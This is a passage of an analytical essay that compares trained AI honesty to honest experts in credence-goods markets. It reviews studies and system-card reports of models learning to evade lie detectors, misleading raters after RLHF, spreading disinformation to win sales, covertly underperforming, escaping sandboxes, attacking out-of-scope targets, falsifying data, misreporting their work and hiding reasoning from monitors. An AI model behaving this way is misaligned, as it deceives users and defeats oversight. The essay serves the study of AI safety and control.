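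The detector is a simple statistical classifier that reads the original model's activations as that model processes an answer. Cundy and Gleave tested it on 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one says there have been no problems. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicted information in the prompt.

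They simulated the raters with a formula based on three rewards:

- 2 points for a lie that the detector misses
- 1 point for the truth
- −1 point for a lie that the detector catches

A simulated rater chooses an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave report that it chooses a detected lie 5% of the time, but their formula gives 12%.

If the detector catches a share *t* of lies and a model can't tell which ones, a lie earns

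2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

on average. This is less than the 1 point for telling the truth whenever *t* is above one third. So even a mediocre detector should be enough to make a selfish model honest, provided it lies at random. A model that can work out which lies the detector misses earns 2 points from each of them, and should keep lying unless the detector is perfect.

The result depended on the training method. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. A reward model, which is trained to predict the raters' preferences, scores the answers. In DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of answers and doesn't generate its own during training. Both methods used the same labels.

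| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the deception rate jumped to over 85% once the detector caught less than about three quarters of lies. The model tried different wordings and found ones that the detector missed. With DPO, the rate rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detection. When the detector caught 82% of lies, Cundy and Gleave observed a deception rate of 15%, close to the roughly 17% expected if the model lied only as often as the raters preferred lies. DPO apparently taught the model how often lying was rewarded but not which lies the detector would miss.

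GRPO did well with the 95% detector even though undetected lies still earned the most reward. Cundy and Gleave's explanation is that such lies were so rare in the labelled data that the reward model never learned to favour them. When they gave GRPO a reward model with better information about the true rewards, deception generally increased. So the model stayed honest partly because the reward it was trained on didn't accurately reflect when lying earned more.

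A penalty for changing too much also kept the model honest. GRPO maximises

reward − β × distance,

where the distance measures how far the trained model's answers have drifted from those of a reference model. With a detector that caught around 70% of lies, a low β produced about 90% undetected lies, and the deception rate fell towards zero as β rose. An undetected lie earns 1 point more than the truth, so a model that starts out honest will stay honest if lying would cost it more than a point in penalties. This works much like a lying cost, except that the penalty applies to any drift from the reference model, including drift towards better truthful answers.

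At the lowest β, every answer had shrunk to a label about responding with caution, followed by "Initial reports suggest" and a vague phrase. The detector rated many of the lies it missed as more likely to be lies than truthful answers were, but not by enough to flag them. A stricter threshold could have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

The number of false alarms a developer will tolerate therefore matters a great deal. The detector caught about 68% of lies when set to flag one truthful answer in a thousand, and about 91% when set to flag ten. GRPO could easily produce a model that lied at the first setting, but mostly didn't at the second. The second setting requires nine more reviews per thousand truthful answers, which a developer trying to save money on expensive raters would be tempted to cut.

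Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, training methods with little exploration, a strong penalty for drift from the original model, and a second detector kept out of training. Their test conditions were fairly favourable, since the models had up to 8 billion parameters and had already been trained in honesty, and the expensive raters could always find the truth in the prompt. In a real credence-goods market, perhaps nobody could label even the first 5% of the examples. Developers also tend to use weaker drift penalties for their latest reasoning models, and larger models might need fewer examples to learn which lies go unnoticed.

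### Raters who cannot check the answer

Without a detector, the reward depends entirely on what raters can see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects people's approval. People had a few minutes to judge each of a model's answers, which were either replies to questions about long texts or computer programs. After the training, they approved of more answers, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

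The researchers then repeated the training with a perfect reward, which the model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness improved, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the reward didn't depend on how well the model explained its answers, so evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure.

Together, these two results suggest that customers' satisfaction is a poor way to judge an expert. One kind of training pleased people without improving the answers, and the other improved the answers but hardly pleased people. However, the experiment is about people being misled, which can happen without the model lying. The model may have learned to argue well for whatever answer it had, without believing that the answer was wrong.

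*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is about this kind of indifference. It borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of "bullshit" for statements made without regard to whether they are true. A liar needs some idea of the truth in order to avoid it, but a bullshitter doesn't care. The paper's Bullshit Index compares how likely the model thinks a statement is with whether it asserts the statement:

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and assertion|.

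Suppose a shopping assistant is 90% sure that each of two cameras is waterproof and only 10% sure about each of two others. If it says the first two are waterproof and the others are not, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it says the reverse, the correlation is −1, but the index is still 0 because its claims still depend on its beliefs. If it says the first and third are waterproof but the second and fourth are not, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. MASK would count no lies in the first case, four in the second and two in the third. The third case is therefore the worst by the index, and the second is the worst by MASK. A customer would probably also consider the second case worst, since its advice would consistently mislead him, while the advice in the third would be no better than chance.

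The paper also classifies misleading language into four kinds: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. A mechanic who says "lots of cars this age need a new cooler" to an owner whose car needs a gasket is paltering. The tests included a marketplace setting, questions about politics, and 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants. RLHF made the models' bullshit significantly worse. Prompting them to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular. On political questions, the models relied mostly on weasel words.

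MASK would miss much of this, because it counts a phrase like "some people say" as taking no position, and so not as lying. A model that learned to replace false claims with vague ones would score higher on MASK without becoming more useful to people who rely on it. The high scores since 2025 don't show that this has happened, but they can't rule it out, because they combine honest and evasive answers. Scale Labs puts evasions and missing beliefs at roughly 25 to 35% of responses across models. At that rate, a model with a score of 96% would be openly honest in 61 to 71% of cases.

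### Training models to win customers

People who rate answers for a developer usually have no reason to want a false one. Businesses may instead train models on sales, so the reward depends directly on the customer's decision. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated such training for sellers, election candidates and social media accounts. Models wrote competing messages, a simulated audience chose between them, and training on the audience's reactions made the models better at winning.

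| Setting | What the model gained | What increased along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The models became more deceptive even though their instructions told them to stay truthful. El and Zou take this as evidence that current safeguards are fragile. The results are also more worrying than those for Erlei's self-interested experts, because those experts were prompted to maximise their own payoff.

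The percentages are relative changes, so an increase of 188.6% means nearly three times as much disinformation, which could still be rare if there was very little to begin with. The audience was also simulated, and real customers might notice exaggeration sooner or punish a seller whose product disappoints them. The figures don't show that deception caused the extra sales. Training may have made the messages more vivid and confident, and the false claims may have been a side effect that persuaded nobody. In that case, a seller could remove them without losing sales and would have good reason to do so. Comparing the same messages with and without the false claims would show whether those claims increased sales.

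A mechanic who loses customers to a dishonest rival may decide to stay honest and earn less. An AI model doesn't have that option if its developer keeps rewarding whatever behavior attracts customers. Rewarding only sales can train the model to deceive customers even when the developer doesn't intend it.

### What developers report about their newest models

Developers have published several results on whether models released since September 2026 follow their instructions when breaking them would help. These tests are related to honesty, since a model that cheats often has a reason to hide it, but they don't measure whether a model says what it believes.

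OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the company's most aligned, meaning the one that best follows human intentions. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond their authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The company had built the test in response to a particular failure, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more cautious, warning in an update six days after publication that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. The same update revised a section on "verbalized metagaming", OpenAI's term for a model reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded.

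According to the system card, as quoted by the news site Transformer, OpenAI would probably be unable to catch Astra if it tried to underperform covertly. Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as being very worried that Astra is deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it doesn't like. This is one employee's suspicion, and the system card also includes extensive results that suggest Astra is better aligned than earlier models. But deliberate underperformance would mislead the people testing the model, and so undermine those results.

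Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It also reports that in longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 5, on requests involving influence operations. That is a test of harmlessness, but it overlaps with honesty because MASK counts writing disinformation on request as a lie.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which being honest about failure would have meant leaving most tasks unsolved. Anthropic gave the model more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and the model could solve most of them only by getting out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in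 3.1% of cases, about the same as Opus 5.5 at 3.3%, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1.

That is a large improvement within one line of models. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to write that it might be in a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Ren and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem in MASK by leaving out placeholder names like "John Doe" and "ABC Company", which can make a prompt look like a test. Leaving out such names probably won't be enough to hide a test from a model that is good at recognising one.

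## Whether trained honesty can stand in for missing checks

Honest experts can keep a market going when customers have no way to check their work. If developers can train a model to be honest, perhaps people could rely on it in the same way. The argument has three steps:

1. Honest experts can sustain a market that lacks checks.
2. Training can make an AI model honest.
3. Therefore people can rely on an honest model where they cannot check its answers.

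The claim about markets is true only if enough experts are honest and customers know it. In the laboratory game, λ*, the smallest share of honest experts at which customers will trade, was 0.52 when experts charged 6 points for either treatment and 0.66 at prices of 4 and 8. Experts in that game also diagnose every problem correctly. No model does, and someone who can't check a model's answers usually can't check its competence either. If honest experts misdiagnosed one problem in ten, their customers would average 3.5 points instead of 4 at prices of 4 and 8, and λ* would rise from 0.66 to 0.71.

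A bigger problem is that "honest" means different things in the claim about markets and the claim about training. In the first, an honest mechanic fits a gasket even when she could sell a new cooler without anyone knowing. In the second, developers call a model honest when it does well on questions whose answers they know. The conclusion follows only if a model that is honest on those questions is also honest on questions whose answers they don't know.

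### Where a model's honesty comes from

A mechanic usually learned to be honest long before she had customers, so their ignorance gives her chances to cheat but didn't shape her character. A model, by contrast, learns honesty in the same training that rewards it for pleasing people, and Cundy and Gleave's experiments showed that such training can teach a model to exploit what raters miss. Raters often miss the same faults that customers can't see, which are the faults for which customers most need an honest expert.

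Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a reward with a gap of this kind. In one task, a model says whether a computer program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input that makes the program fail, and a checker tries that input. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, so the answer "correct" isn't checked and always gets the reward, even when the model is bluffing about a buggy program.

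A model receives reward b for answering "correct" and reward r for a working counterexample. If its counterexamples work with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average, so honesty should survive when pr/b is above 1. One coding model started with p = 0.735, so r had to be more than 1.36 times b. The researchers tried seven combinations of small models and tasks, including logic puzzles and school maths. Above the threshold, the model ended every run honest more than 20% of the time. Below it, honesty usually collapsed unless the model improved at the task quickly enough for honest attempts to earn more than bluffing.

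The models therefore behaved much like selfish experts, with pr = b corresponding to equal-markup prices. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained one model on a generous reward first and then cut the reward for honest attempts. It stayed at least 67% honest, while the same model trained on the lower reward from the start ended at most 47% honest. But the generous phase had raised its success rate from 66% to 77%, so honest attempts still yielded about 7% more reward than bluffing after the cut. When the reward for honest attempts was too high, at three times the reward for a bluff, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

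The contrast with people is only partial. Parents can't read a child's mind, so they praise what looks honest and punish the lies they catch, yet many children grow up to be honest when nobody is checking. Feedback on behaviour can evidently help to produce honesty that outlasts the feedback, at least in people. But people also feel guilt and care what others think of them, and it's unclear whether training gives a model anything comparable.

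Developers can also reward honesty separately from pleasing people, as OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* does, but the result still depends on the model that judges the confessions. A comment on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* distinguishes random errors in the judge's verdicts from bias. A judge that gets 20% of verdicts wrong at random still rewards true confessions four times as often as false ones, but a judge that always accepts a particular excuse teaches the model to use it.

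### From checkable to uncheckable questions

Honesty might also spread from questions that raters can check to questions they can't. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of a model that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check its answers about those measurements, but the reports don't mention sunshine, so the reward can't depend on whether its answers about sunshine are correct.

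Suppose the developers check answers against the reports. While the wind gauge works, a model that says what it believes and a model that has learned to say what the developers will accept give the same answers and earn the same reward. If the gauge jams and shows no wind, the first model might work out from the other readings that it is windy and say so, while the second answers "no wind".

The paper's main theorem is that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest model, even if the feedback is always correct. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce either model. Experiments can give a rough idea, and several recent ones are encouraging.

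Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. The researchers then gave both the original and fine-tuned models long tasks with a secret second goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told them to keep the goal confidential. When the researchers asked afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret goal. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it and made almost no false confessions.

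Admitting a wrong answer in a quiz is very different from admitting a secret goal, so this generalisation is surprisingly broad. But the fine-tuned model pursued its secret goals as successfully as before. The goals were also written in its prompt, and a motive picked up in training might be harder for a model to report.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception and honesty, than a model given the same amount of training without this addition. Training the traits only in conversations about health also reduced deception in other subjects. The trained model was harder to push into bad behaviour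 with hostile prompts, though it responded normally to helpful ones.

Other training has generalised less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an attempt to shape a model's behaviour by training it on "aligned" or "misaligned" documents before its final stage of training. The effects of the misaligned documents tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and the choice of documents made little difference in realistic chat and agent tests. How well training generalises seems to depend on both its method and its timing.

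OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of whether a model tells users the truth about its own work. Sol misrepresented its coding work about four times as often and was about ten times as likely to fail to mention that its search tool wasn't working.

In all these experiments, somebody knew enough to grade the model's answers. The results are good evidence that honesty can spread to new subjects and tasks, but only indirect evidence about questions that nobody can grade. In a closer test, researchers would train a model with raters who can check only easy questions, then ask it harder questions whose answers the researchers know but the raters couldn't have found.

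### What a clean record can show

An agent is conditionally honest if it behaves honestly only when it expects to be checked. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 50% chance of being honest, a 40% chance of being conditionally honest, and a 10% chance of being openly selfish. A selfish model clever enough to behave well in tests would count as conditionally honest.

| Type of model | Chance before testing | When it expects a check | When it expects no check | Chance after many clean tests |
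|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | Honest | Honest | 0.56 |
| Conditionally honest | 0.40 | Honest | Cheats | 0.44 |
| Openly selfish | 0.10 | Cheats | Cheats | Almost 0 |

The tests expose an openly selfish model, so passing them raises the chance that a model is honest to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the model recognises every test, more tests can't raise that chance, because honest and conditionally honest models give the same answers.

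The tests still make a difference. Before them, the chance of honesty was 0.50, too low for customers to trade at any of the prices above. After them, at 0.56, a customer who pays a single price of 6 can expect about 1.8 points, slightly more than the 1.6 he gets by staying out. At prices of 4 and 8 he can expect only 0.9, so he should still stay out.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a general version of this result in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If two kinds of model behave the same way in every test, the results can't show which kind the developers have. He also fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply when the prompt clearly signalled a test and to behave differently without that signal. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not that it often does. He still considers tests useful because they reveal specific failures and show how a model behaves under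 the conditions tested.

The limit disappears if the model sometimes fails to recognise a test. Suppose a dishonest model misses one test in a hundred, independently each time, and cheats whenever it does. After 50 clean tests, the chance that the model is honest would be 0.67, just enough for trade at prices of 4 and 8. If a dishonest model missed one in ten, 20 clean tests would raise the chance to 0.91. So a few convincing tests can give more evidence of honesty than thousands of obvious ones. But the tests may all share a clue that lets the model recognise them. Each test needs a question whose answer somebody knows, and a model might be honest on exactly those questions.

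Economists avoid much of this problem by making cheating safe. The students in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment knew they were in a study, but they kept the money they made by undertreating customers, and nobody punished them. A student who was honest only for fear of being caught had little reason not to cheat, although some may have behaved better because researchers were recording their choices.

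A developer can't easily make cheating safe for a model. If the model cheats in a test, the developer will probably retrain it or not release it. The developer could promise to do neither, but the model would have little reason to believe the promise, and keeping it might mean releasing a dishonest model.

### Models that recognise tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training greatly reduced this behaviour in tests. But the trained models also remarked more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

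A model can also detect the difference between a test and ordinary use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models whose weights are public, using linear probes, which are simple statistical tools that read information from a model's activations. In every model, a probe given one test prompt and one prompt from ordinary use would pick out the test more than 70% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that this awareness increased with size. Neither result shows that the models acted on the difference, but a conditionally honest model would have the information it needed.

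Apollo also tested a near-final version of Astra, and OpenAI published the results in its system card. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt included an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. Yet Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 41% of samples at one high effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

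About half of the samples at the highest setting contained no such remark. If Astra didn't recognise those tests, its good behaviour in them means more. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI found that Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than earlier models could, and could do more without written reasoning. Transformer reports that, without written reasoning, Astra solved maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour.

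Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets that weren't part of the challenge, for example by trying to slip malicious code into a public software project. Stating more clearly that the internet was off limits cut this to 2 runs in 500. Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated, so some of these attacks may be weak evidence of what it would do on a real network. But OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

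More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of its coding tool and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next turn, while another model simulated the results of their actions. A monitor found serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Sol was also asked to tell Astra's simulated work from the original. It mistook the simulation for the real one 43% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

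This is probably better evidence than a set of invented dilemmas, but Astra's reasoning still mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these cases, compared with 0.8% of the original conversations. Excluding the cases where either model mentioned being tested made little difference, and Astra still got about 57% fewer serious flags. But the monitor read the models' written reasoning and could have missed misbehaviour that left no trace there.

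### Many copies of one expert

A car owner who doubts one mechanic can ask three others. If each of the four independently has a 70% chance of being honest, the chance that at least one is honest is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%. If he instead asks four copies of the same AI model, and the copies are either all honest or all dishonest, the chance is still 70%. Extra copies would therefore not help Dutta and Sen's mechanism, which needs only one partially honest person in a group of at least three.

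Independence also makes it very unlikely that a whole market is dishonest at once. If each of 1,000 garages independently had a 70% chance of being honest, about 700 would be honest, and the number would almost certainly be between 650 and 750. If they all used the same model, there would be a 70% chance that every garage was honest and a 30% chance that none was. A single customer would face the same 30% risk of choosing a dishonest garage in both markets.

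Copies of a model do tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between the forecasting errors of copies. If n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, so ten copies are worth about 1.4. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone.

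Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate how diverse a group of models is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make similar mistakes, which also affects systems where one model judges another.

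These estimates depend on what counts as independent. Jo (2026) shows in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the apparent excess agreement can almost vanish when the analyst chooses a different baseline or different models and questions. For example, if some questions are harder than others, unrelated models will tend to fail on the same ones.

Evidence that models make the same mistakes doesn't show that they lie in the same situations. MASK scores among leading models in 2025 ranged from about 43% to 95%, so models from different developers are not all equally honest. There is more direct evidence that copies of one model act alike, since copies with the same prompt in Erlei and Meub's markets mostly had fraud rates near 0 or 100%.

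Copies of a model are easier to check than independent experts, because catching one copy cheating is a warning about all of them, while one mechanic's cheating is little evidence about other mechanics. Developers can also ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing only one detail, such as whether the prompt mentions a monitor. This would be impossible with a mechanic, because she would remember the earlier attempts.

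### Looking inside the model

Developers can also examine a model's activations. If a probe could read what a model believes, they might detect a lie without knowing the right answer themselves. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to one of their models before reinforcement learning. After the model learned to bluff on logic puzzles during that training, they could still use the same probe to read the correct answer from its activations, which is encouraging for developers who hope to recover the truth from a model that bluffs.

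Changing a model's activations can also make its answers more honest. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) pushed the activations in an honest direction while the model was answering, without retraining it. They spread the push across layers, with its strength following a bell curve. On MASK, this made six of the seven models tested more honest than either no push or a push at a single layer.

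Both methods have the same weakness as behavioural tests. Researchers need known answers to confirm that a probe tracks the truth, and on other questions it might track what people would believe. In the jammed wind gauge example, a probe fitted while the gauge was working could track either the real wind or the reported wind. A probe is also more useful if developers keep it out of training, since the models in Cundy and Gleave's experiments learned to evade the detector.

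A model's written reasoning is easier to examine but may be getting less reliable. In OpenAI's tests, just telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less, which occasionally let it escape detection. Critics worry about this kind of conditional behaviour, although OpenAI had designed many of its monitoring tests to encourage evasion. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as being "deeply worried" about the trend.

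### How much to rely on trained honesty

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour by Astra and monitoring an additional layer of protection. OpenAI also writes in the system card that there is "no substitute" for alignment. OpenAI means more by alignment than honesty, but the case for relying on honesty is similar. A monitor that sees only a model's actions can't always distinguish an honest mistake from deliberate underperformance, and monitors that read the model's reasoning are becoming less reliable. If checks get weaker as models improve, more depends on what the model is disposed to do.

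In practice, OpenAI comes close to treating trained honesty as one safeguard among several. It monitors all of Astra's tool use, which takes considerable computing power, and wants auditing methods that don't depend on written reasoning.

Layers of protection help most when they fail at different times. Suppose a model deceives people in 1% of cases and a monitor catches 90% of deceptions. If the two fail independently, deception goes undetected in 0.1% of cases. If the model deceives people only when it correctly predicts that the monitor will miss it, deception goes undetected in the full 1%. Conditional honesty therefore weakens the other layers. A monitor built from a similar model may also share the first model's blind spots.

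Researchers who work on "AI control" prefer not to rely on a model's honesty. They design safeguards that should hold even if the model is trying to get around them, so they don't have to find out what the model is really like. For example, a weaker but more trusted model may review its work and pass the most suspicious cases to people. This works only if the reviewers can recognise bad work, which the customer in a credence-goods market can't do. If nobody can recognise bad work, the only way to avoid relying on the model's honesty is to do without its answers, just as the customer in the game can stay out and take his 1.6 points.

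How likely a model must be to be honest before someone relies on it depends on the stakes. Suppose someone gains G if the model is honest and loses L if it isn't. Relying on it makes sense when the chance of honesty is above L/(G + L). At the 0.56 in the example, L must be less than 1.25 times G. That chance might be high enough for someone asking which of two similar cameras to buy. Someone deciding whether to have surgery, with nine times as much to lose as to gain, would need a chance above 0.9. The three positions partly reflect different views of what is at stake.

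In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes didn't accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users about its work.

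The decision shows that tests can catch a dishonest model, at least if it doesn't hide its dishonesty, and that a company will sometimes give up a release because of them. It also shows that honesty doesn't automatically carry over to the next model, since the older GPT-6 Astra had done much better on similar tests only weeks earlier. People who trusted Astra would have had no good reason to extend that trust to the new model.

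Critics want someone other than the developer to make such decisions. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI has said that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Outside testers would have less reason to excuse a bad result, but a model that can tell when it is being tested could mislead them too.

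Engadget also reports that OpenAI will investigate the cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. Retraining a failed model is riskier than discarding it, because the model may learn to pass the tests without becoming honest. In the invented example, 56% of the remaining models are honest after the developer discards the openly selfish tenth. If the developer instead retrained that tenth and they all became honest, the share would be 60%, still too low for trade at prices of 4 and 8. If they all learned to behave well only when they expected a check, the share would be 50%, too low even for trade at a single price of 6.
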